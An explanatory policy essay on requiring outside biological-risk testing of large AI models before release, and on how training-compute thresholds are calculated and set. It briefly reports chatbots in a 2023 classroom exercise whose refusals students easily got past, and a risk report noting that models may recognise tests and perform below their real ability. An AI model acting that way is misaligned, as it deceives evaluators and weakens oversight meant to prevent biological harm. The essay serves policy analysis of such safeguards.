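# Third-party testing of large AI models for biological risk before release, and the size thresholds that trigger it

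## What is being proposed, and where the idea came from

Third-party biological testing before release is a proposed requirement for developers of large AI models. In its simplest form, a developer that trains a model above a set size must have an outside body test it for biological risk, and must hold it back from the public until the result is in. Biological risk means the chance that the model helps someone obtain, make, modify or release a harmful biological agent. Size only determines which models need a test, and a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The testers then assess whether the model is dangerous.

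Something close to this already happens by voluntary agreement. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, an American organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, early access to versions of its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers sent preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Before the release, the test led OpenAI to change the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. With the outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards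 had refused throughout, so the weakness was in the backup protection. A mandatory rule would make a process like this a condition of release for every model above the size threshold, including models whose developers would not agree to it voluntarily.

### The terms

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts to improve its outputs. The number of parameters is the older measure of a model's size. Policy proposals now mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to do that many.

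A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some duty applies. Training compute doesn't measure what a model can do, so developers' own safety policies tend to rely on capability thresholds, which are specified levels of dangerous ability at which a duty or safeguard applies. The proposal uses both ideas by requiring models above a compute threshold to be tested for dangerous abilities.

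A third-party evaluation, or outside evaluation, is a test of a model by a body other than its developer, whether a government institute, a non-profit or a company. An audit checks whether a developer follows its stated safety procedures. A developer could follow them all, pass the audit, and still have a model that gives dangerous help. "Pre-deployment" means before a developer makes a model available to users. The developer's own staff may have been working with the model for weeks by then, so whoever drafts a rule has to decide whether that internal use counts as deployment.

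Most disagreements about biological risk are about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. The amount of uplift depends heavily on the baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, an October 2026 news report on a chemistry test, explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. By that definition, a chatbot that only repeats the first page of a web search gives a beginner plenty of uplift, though it gives none compared with the internet.

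An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The timing of a test matters most for these models. A developer that offers a model only through its own website can add filters later or withdraw the model. Once the parameters are public, other people can remove the safeguards and share the altered model. Nobody can recall the copies, so a test after release would come too late to change who has the model.

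### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The proposal responds to two fears, each about a different kind of model. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished them in a way that people in the field still use.

One of Sandbrink's worries was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly from text, would put existing knowledge within reach of more people. Unlike a search engine, which returns documents, a language model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise points the user did not know to ask about. His main historical example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but, on one hypothesis, misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working with. He also failed at a laboratory step for which he had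 written instructions. Sandbrink thought a good AI assistant might have helped with both problems, though he granted that the cult had other reasons for failing.

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and this may limit how much a chatbot can help. Sandbrink divided this knowledge into three kinds. The first is manual skill, such as practised pipetting, which a chatbot will probably not supply. The second consists of small adjustments that are left out of published methods but that an experienced colleague could explain. The third arises only where several specialisms meet. He expected AI assistants to make the last two kinds less of a barrier. He left open the empirical question of how much each kind contributes to the real barrier. He also argued that if people come to believe the work is easier, more of them will try, which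 raises the odds that one succeeds.

Sandbrink's other worry concerns biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. He called the ones that help users design proteins or other biological agents "biological design tools". These tools mostly help people who are already skilled, but they could raise the ceiling of harm, because an expert group might design an agent worse than anything found in nature. Governments might also find such weapons more attractive. The United States left its 1960s biological weapons out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops, and a more predictable agent would weaken that kind of reason for restraint. Existing controls would also become less effective, since many of them depend on lists of known agents and sequences. Sandbrink still considered terrorism with a designed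 pathogen improbable, because few people want it and the work would take considerable skill, time and money. He was most troubled by the combination of the two kinds of model, because language models that make the design tools easy to use would give many people the ability to cause this greater harm.

In 2023 he described most of these risks as speculative, but the division has lasted. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, from November 2026, describes the same two streams of development, general language models and biological design tools. According to the article, general models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute and data, whereas a relatively small biology model, adapted with good data, can already design new viruses that infect bacteria. A size threshold high enough to cover only the largest chatbots could therefore miss many of the biological design tools that raise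 concern.

### The MIT classroom exercise

The best-known early demonstration of the first worry took place in a classroom. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise from an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". ("Dual-use" describes knowledge or technology that can be used for good or harm.) Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, conceived the exercise. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences was excluded. Each group had one computer and an hour. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. Their task was to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic.

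By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens. Two came up in all three groups, and the other two came up in one group each. The chatbots had also outlined how scientists obtain such agents, pointed the students to published methods and commercial suppliers, and suggested ways to work around a lack of laboratory skill. Two groups met occasional refusals but easily got past them, and the third met none. The chatbots also made mistakes, such as omitting a material needed for one of the four agents.

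Soice and colleagues concluded from this that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, but their evidence is much too thin for so strong a conclusion. They called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They kept no detailed record of prompts and built the paper from what each group reported at the end. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues also conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to causing a pandemic. They said that the only one of the four agents certain to cause a pandemic if released was out of reach for non-scientists, and that the more accessible agents were unlikely to cause one even if someone released them on purpose.

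The larger gap is the lack of a control group, which Sandbrink pointed out. Without a comparable group searching for the same information on the internet alone, the exercise cannot show uplift, meaning how much the chatbots helped beyond what the students could have found online. The students could also run web searches on their own devices during the hour, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. The exercise does support the narrower claim that the safeguards on widely used chatbots in 2023 did little to stop beginners from getting this kind of help. Later controlled trials tested for uplift, with mixed results.

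The paper's recommendations have outlasted its data. Soice and colleagues wanted developers to remove the most hazardous publications from training data, which they guessed would mean under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen every order, and contract laboratories to check the samples that customers send them. They also wanted independent specialists in catastrophic biological risk to assess, at a bare minimum, every new language model "larger than GPT-3" before the public gets even controlled access.

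That sentence outlines both the testing requirement and the size threshold. GPT-3 was an OpenAI model from 2020, weaker than the GPT-4 that the students had used. Soice and colleagues did not explain why they drew the line there. "Larger" could refer to parameters or to training compute, and they gave no figure for either. Nor did they say who would appoint the testers, what result would count as a failure, or what a developer would then have to do. The proposal was a serviceable rule of thumb for 2023, since it covered the new generation of chatbots and left out older and smaller models, but a legislature could not have enacted it as written.

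OpenAI had already run what Sandbrink called a prototype of testing before release on GPT-4, before that model came out and before the MIT paper appeared. Sandbrink, who used the word "audit" for tests of what a model can do, argued that they should ideally be "external and independent". He also argued that testers should try a model with added tools and further training, since a modified model may do things that the original does not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) credits the MIT exercise with first raising the question of whether AI gives non-experts this kind of help. By the end of 2023, a White House executive order on AI had called for evaluations of whether the technology could lower the barriers to biological and other weapons of mass harm.

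In 2023, Soice and Esvelt, who both listed SecureBio as an affiliation, argued that somebody should test AI models for biological risk. SecureBio itself tested GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. It therefore has long experience of the problem, and also a stake in the debate over such testing.

### The position in late 2026

Leading developers now routinely test their own models for biological risk, and several also invite outsiders to test them, though most of the work is still done in-house. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) describes internal testing programmes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that technology companies have themselves called for independent assessment and more government oversight.

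*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a US system of voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials, and growing calls to replace it with government review of new models. That review would probably take place at the testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, FedScoop reports, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The accord that several large AI companies signed at the White House in the autumn of 2026 is also voluntary. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official there, objected that it leaves the companies largely free to decide what their safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) called for independent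 evaluators to test models before deployment, and for governments to agree in advance on specific warning signs and the action each should trigger. His warning signs concern what people manage to do with a model, such as someone without advanced biological training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. None of them is based on a model's size.

The European Union, California and New York nevertheless use model size, measured by training compute, to help decide which developers their AI laws cover. But a developer can be covered by such a law without having to let outsiders test its model.

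## The case for requiring an outside test, and the case against

People who want a testing law usually make three claims. The first is that outside testing is useful because it reveals facts about a model that the developer missed or left out. The second is that testing should be compulsory. The third is that developers should have to wait for the result before releasing a model, and that a bad result could block the release. These claims need separate arguments. For example, a law could require a test but leave the release decision to the developer.

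The argument for the full requirement runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model helped someone cause a biological disaster, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that built it.
2. Developers gain from early release, and they grade their own tests.
3. Nobody can undo the release of a model's parameters.
4. Governments hold some of the knowledge that testers need to judge whether a model is dangerous.
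5. Under competition, developers can narrow their voluntary testing or drop it.
6. So the law should require an outside test, and developers should wait for its result before release.

### Who would bear the harm

RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, built a biosecurity strategy around events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. No company could compensate the public for losses of that size. A developer risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but it cannot lose more than it is worth. If it weighs only its own losses, it will spend less on prevention than the public would want.

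This is the usual economic case for regulating a dangerous industry, and it supports some kind of compulsion. But it supports compulsory insurance or stricter liability equally well, so it doesn't show that testing is the right thing to require. It also doesn't show that disaster is likely. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

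### Developers grading their own tests

Developers had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on significant new models. But according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested its model.

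*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three of the most detailed safety reports that developers published in spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares each report with STREAM, a checklist for reporting on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The checklist was introduced in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Usually two analysts scored each benchmark separately, then all three authors settled any differences. The companies had a chance to object.

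Sixteen of 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, and the other seven by none. That count overstates how well each company reported, because it combines the best reporting from all of them. OpenAI's report covered 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's covered at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. All three reports lacked sample questions and a full account of elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or further training, to bring out the most a model can do. None of the companies said concretely what result would have changed its conclusion, so a developer could explain away a bad score after seeing it.

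Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in a format with one right answer to pick, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores in OpenAI's format had probably reached their maximum, which hid a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have chosen an easy test deliberately.

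The o3 case is good evidence that outside testing is useful. The comparison as a whole is weaker evidence that it should be required. The comparison covers three reports from one season, and it measures what companies wrote down rather than how well they tested. A rule about publication could fix much of what it found. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

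Later evidence is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies and noted that Anthropic had built some of its virology tasks with SecureBio, so an "in-house" test can include substantial outside work. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* (April 2026) that OpenAI's report on that model was thin compared with Anthropic's recent ones, and was not confident that OpenAI's tests would detect a new dangerous capability. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers of open-weight models often warn of harmful content in general terms without describing how they tested for it.

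One episode from 2026 counts both for and against self-reporting. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons content had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that this involved about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic reviewed the exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse, but it raised its own estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". The company found and disclosed the fault itself, but took almost a year to do so. An outside test of the finished model would probably have missed the fault, since it lay in the contractors' platforms, while an audit would have had a better chance of finding it.

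### Irreversible release, government knowledge and competition

Of the five premises, irreversibility most directly supports making release depend on a test, though it applies fully only to open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that her team tested several such models and found that they were comparable in ability to the leading closed ones and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

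The case for delaying a model's release until an outside test is done is weaker if the developer hosts the model itself, because it can withdraw the model later. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable in 2026, after officials began to worry that users could get past its safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (August 2026), the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the model off worldwide. The government later lifted its restrictions. Withdrawing a model doesn't, however, take back the answers that users already have.

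Governments' specialist knowledge is a reason to involve a government institute in testing, but it gives little reason to make testing compulsory. Government laboratories have biologists and secure facilities. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory assessing how GPT-4o could assist people with routine laboratory tasks. Governments also have classified information about weapons programmes that they cannot share with most company staff. A private evaluator without security clearance lacks these advantages, and developers can work with government testers voluntarily.

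Voluntary testing can go well, as OpenAI's work with SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra shows, but it is uneven. SecureBio points out that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the test, and that they don't have to act on the findings. This matters because a malicious user can pick the least protected model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the same set of attacks, some of them on biology, cheaply and repeatedly defeated the safeguards of two leading models but never those of two others. If only careful companies volunteer, the tests miss the models that most need them, and it is hard to see how anything short of a requirement would fix that.

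An American law could bar untested models from sale in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading parameters posted abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Outsiders can supply some of the missing results after release. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured the hacking abilities of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, for which its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had published no such results.

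### Whether the evidence is good enough

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the science is too immature to support mandatory tests. It reviews four published studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The MIT classroom exercise had no control group. RAND gave 45 people either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but published too little for a reader to judge whether chance could explain it. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in every study except the MIT exercise.

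An attacker with a plan would still have to make the agent in a laboratory and release it. Peppin and colleagues cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials. They concluded that AI-enabled biological harm is a future risk rather than an immediate one, and asked for research on the whole chain from intention to release and for more attention to models built for biology. They opposed "mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor", but added that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible". Four of the thirteen authors work at Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop models and so have an interest in how governments regulate them.

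One reply is that the review is dated, since Peppin and colleagues circulated a first version in December 2024 and later trials have used stronger models. Their reading of the early trials is also questionable, because a study of 45 or 100 people can easily miss an important effect. More importantly, thin evidence is a reason to gather more, and outsiders need access to models to do that.

The objection is much stronger against making release depend on a fixed score, because nobody has established what score corresponds to real danger. Guerra wants action but told RAND that it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk". Panjabi accepts that AI has not yet removed the physical barriers of DNA, equipment and laboratory space, but he still wants independent testing before deployment. These positions are consistent if the law requires testing before release and blocks a model's release only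 on strong evidence of danger.

### What a passed test is worth

A pass can give false assurance. If the testers failed to bring out what the model can do, the developer may still advertise the result and officials may relax. Anthropic itself described one way this could happen in its 2026 risk report. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, models may recognise a test more often than researchers think, and could then perform below their real ability.

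Raw test scores can also understate what a model knows if it refuses to answer some questions. In one set of pre-release results, SecureBio noted that two older models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests but did better than the new model on the questions they did answer.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of four chatbots using scenarios about explosives and the power grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the results captured one point in time and came from too few trials to compare the chatbots.

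In-house tests have the same weaknesses, so this is a poor argument for leaving testing to developers. The weaknesses do suggest that a bad result should count for more than a good one. If testers get dangerous help out of a model, they have shown that it can give such help, but if they find nothing, they have shown only that they couldn't get it with the time, access and methods they had. So a rule that holds a model back after a bad result is easier to defend than one that certifies a model as safe after a good one.

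### Burdens and hazards of testing

A test costs money and delays a release, which hurts a small company more than a large one. A size threshold answers most of this objection by exempting small models. Outside testing also extends beyond the makers of the best-known closed chatbots. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Beam with twelve open models, reports that third-party evaluations supported the developer's own rating of the model's biological risk as limited. This is the developer's account, but it suggests that such testing is practical more widely.

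Large open-weight developers have a stronger objection, which is that a bad result might rule out open release altogether because they have no outer filters to rely on. When SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI repaired it and went ahead with the release. Losing open releases would be a real loss. Guerra told RAND that open-weight models support open research and let organisations run AI without relying on anyone else. Supporters of testing usually reply that the stricter treatment matches the greater risk, but that argument is only as strong as the evidence that a particular model is dangerous. A compulsory test that could not block release would burden these developers far less.

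Testing also creates dangerous material. Evaluators need questions whose correct answers are sensitive, and a collection of a model's most dangerous answers would be useful to an attacker. RAND's Meselson Center calls research findings "information hazards" when they have scientific value but someone could misuse them to cause significant harm. Each additional evaluator is another place where such material could leak.

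Developers already hold material like this, so the hazard exists even without a law, and there are ways to contain it. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers black out the sensitive parts of sample questions and show the details they cannot publish to an independent body that vouches for the method. The Government Accountability Office likewise withheld the prompts and methods it used. Still, the hazard is a reason to prefer a few well-secured evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with the wish for many independent ones.

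### Spending the money elsewhere

Some sceptics accept that the risk exists but doubt outside testing as a remedy. They would rather spend the money on physical steps, above all on screening orders for synthetic DNA. RAND's strategy of August 2026 partly supports them. It lists nine measures, and an outside test before release is not a separate one. RAND describes the measures as layers because a determined attacker could get round any one of them. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One expands the screening of customers and of the products they order. Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and a fast response to outbreaks. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing the warning signs.

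RAND also distinguishes between lone attackers and states. Losing access to materials or information may stop an individual, but a state programme can work around such barriers, so testing chatbots before release would do little to stop a state. A state is more likely to respond to the cost of an attack or the chance of being caught.

But RAND does not rank DNA screening above work on AI models, and screening has gaps too. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that screening rules do not bind the whole private market. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* raises the same concern as Sandbrink about controls that depend on fixed lists, though it says that designing new organisms easily is well beyond current AI. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asked for investment in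 both model evaluation and DNA screening.

RAND's announcement doesn't compare how much risk each measure removes for its cost, so it doesn't show that the money would do more if spent on the physical steps. If developers pay for the tests, cancelling them would not free any public money for screening. The layers also depend on one another. RAND wants managed access, under which only approved users get the most sensitive tools, and somebody has to test the models to find out which ones need it. I think the objection is a good reason not to treat a pre-release test as the main defence, but not a reason to go without one.

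### Procurement rules and liability protection

SecureBio has proposed a middle course for the United States. Any model that the federal government buys or deploys would need an independent biological evaluation. Developers that submitted their models for testing and addressed the risks it found would get some protection from legal liability (a safe harbour). Developers already risk liability if their models contribute to harm, so SecureBio expects the offer to persuade them to test early.

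This scheme would make testing compulsory for companies that sell to the government and attractive to many others. Developers would still decide when to release their models, so nobody would have to set a pass mark for release. But a developer that gives its parameters away, sells nothing to the government and has little fear of American courts could ignore both parts of the scheme, and a release of parameters can't be undone.

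The threat of lawsuits is one of the few things that make developers bear some of the harm they might cause to others. If a shallow test were enough to gain liability protection, the public could end up less safe than before. That protection would have to depend on a thorough test and an adequate repair, and somebody would have to judge both. SecureBio leaves open who would have the authority to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and what should happen next.

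## Training compute as a trigger: how it is measured and where the line is set

If a law requires outside tests, developers need to know which models it covers before anyone has tested them. The MIT group set the threshold at models "larger than GPT-3" but did not specify how to measure size. Regulators in the United States and the European Union chose training compute as the measure.

### Why compute rather than parameters

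Parameters are easy to count, but Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can change the number a great deal without much changing what the model can do. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters, so a model with an enormous total can do the work of a much smaller one. A developer can also prune a finished model, deleting parameters that contribute little, and bring it under a parameter limit with most of its ability intact. A parameter count also doesn't reflect how much data the model learned from.

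A developer can work out training compute early from the number of parameters in use and the amount of data. It also has to budget for a large run, which occupies thousands of processors for months. The EU AI Act relies on this advance planning. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals note that training a general-purpose model involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer should know in advance that it will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers can be sure of this one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

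Compute is also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the processor time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A compute threshold therefore spares most universities and start-ups without a special exemption. This protection weakens as chips improve, because the computation that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model if it uses the same methods.

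The main argument for using compute is that it has tracked general ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a language model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Models with lower loss tend to do better on other tasks too. But Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well and performance on any single task poorly. A regulator can therefore use compute to identify models that are probably among the more capable ones, but not to determine whether a model is good at virology.

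### The formula and two examples

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a fragment of a word.

The 6 is the approximate number of multiplications and additions per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to correct its errors, which takes four more. For each parameter, one multiplication and one addition pass the error back to the previous layer, and another multiplication and addition calculate how the parameter should change. The estimate leaves out some smaller steps, which add very little.

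Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU line of 10^25 and well under half of the American line of 10^26.

One can check such a figure by multiplying the number of processors by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and the share achieved is normally 20% to 60%. At 40%, the run would have taken about 67 days, which fits the two to four months they consider typical for leading models.

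Now take a sparse model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and assume that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any computing, so only they go into the formula:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This model has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a quarter of the compute to train, and it falls just below the EU threshold. Putting all 1.05 trillion parameters into the formula would give 1.9 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

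Assuming 34 trillion tokens of training data instead of 30 trillion would bring the sparse model to 10^25. The choice of method can matter just as much. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that those from the formula and those from hardware records differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the hardware-based estimate for the sparse model were 1.4 times the formula's, it would be about 1.2 × 10^25 and the model would be covered. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both numbers and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which in this case would be slightly above the threshold.

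A 40% error doesn't matter for a model ten times over the threshold, but a developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to pick the method that gives a lower figure. Regulators would have trouble noticing this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the existing threshold rules all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Cloud companies could in principle confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model, but Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators have the legal power to demand those records under the AI Act.

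### What counts as training

The formula describes pre-training, a single long run over a fixed set of data. Developers now do much more than that before releasing a model, so a rule has to specify which parts count toward the threshold.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out of the compute count because it usually added only about 1% to pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and because developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The recitals of the AI Act instead count any activity meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning. The 2025 study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommends counting by default everything that directly changes the final model's parameters. By then, training after the pre-training stage could use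 a larger share of the compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built to reason through problems step by step, that share was roughly 20%.

Even a complete count of training compute can understate the effect of a small amount of further training. One stage of fine-tuning for Tülu 405B, an open model, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about one part in 80,000 of the roughly 4 × 10^25 used for the original training. The stage improved the model's average score only a little, but Erben and colleagues warn that such low-compute techniques can greatly strengthen particular abilities. A round of fine-tuning on virology would also barely change the total, even if it made the model more useful to an attacker.

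A company that modifies somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, can also take on the duties for the most advanced models. Pinsent Masons, writing while the Commission's guidance was still in draft, described a rule under which this happens if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. Few companies that adapt a model for their own customers would use anywhere near that much compute.

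In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Most of the computing can go into the attempts. The Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, which Erben and colleagues give as an example, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another model.

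Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce it, because developers can reuse the text for other models, much like text written by people. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the recitals of the AI Act, which include synthetic data generation in the count. An auditor would also struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model had written, or which model wrote them.

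The choice of rule makes a large difference for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Under the 2025 proposal, the developer would count the compute used to run the large model as a teacher, but not the compute used to train it. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so if Llama 3.1 405B processed a trillion tokens as the teacher for a smaller model, it would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 2% of the compute used to train Llama. The smaller model could therefore benefit from a training run far above the line and stay well below it. But counting the teacher's whole training run would put even a tiny, fairly weak model over the line if it had learned from a large one.

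To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed records for techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for them. The regulator would need to use that power often, as the DeepSeek-R1 example shows. Computing done while a model answers a user is not part of training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the EU Act nor the American order attached any duty to it.

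### How regulators chose 10^25 and 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Biden administration had already reused the 10^26 threshold in its AI export rules.

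The general threshold was meant for future models. As of July 2024, nine months after the order, Heim and Koessler found no model that its developer had officially reported above 10^26. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest 2023 model in the data analysed in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), had taken about 5 × 10^25. The order therefore required no report on any model then on sale, but it would have applied to a new model with twice the compute of the largest.

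The EU line of 10^25 applied to existing models from the start. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. In July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed the line, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it. Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. The European Commission has said that the line was meant "to capture the most advanced models" and that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler had given a figure several times smaller for the same amount of computing, but called it optimistic.

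The US and the EU both based their thresholds on the models of 2023, with the US threshold set just above the leading models and the EU threshold just below them. Heim and Koessler consider both policies reasonable. A threshold above the existing models focuses attention on models whose abilities nobody has seen yet. A threshold at the level of the leading models also lets a government check what developers say about products already in use. Heim and Koessler mention a third option, a threshold well below the leading models, which would leave a wide margin of safety but require many pointless assessments.

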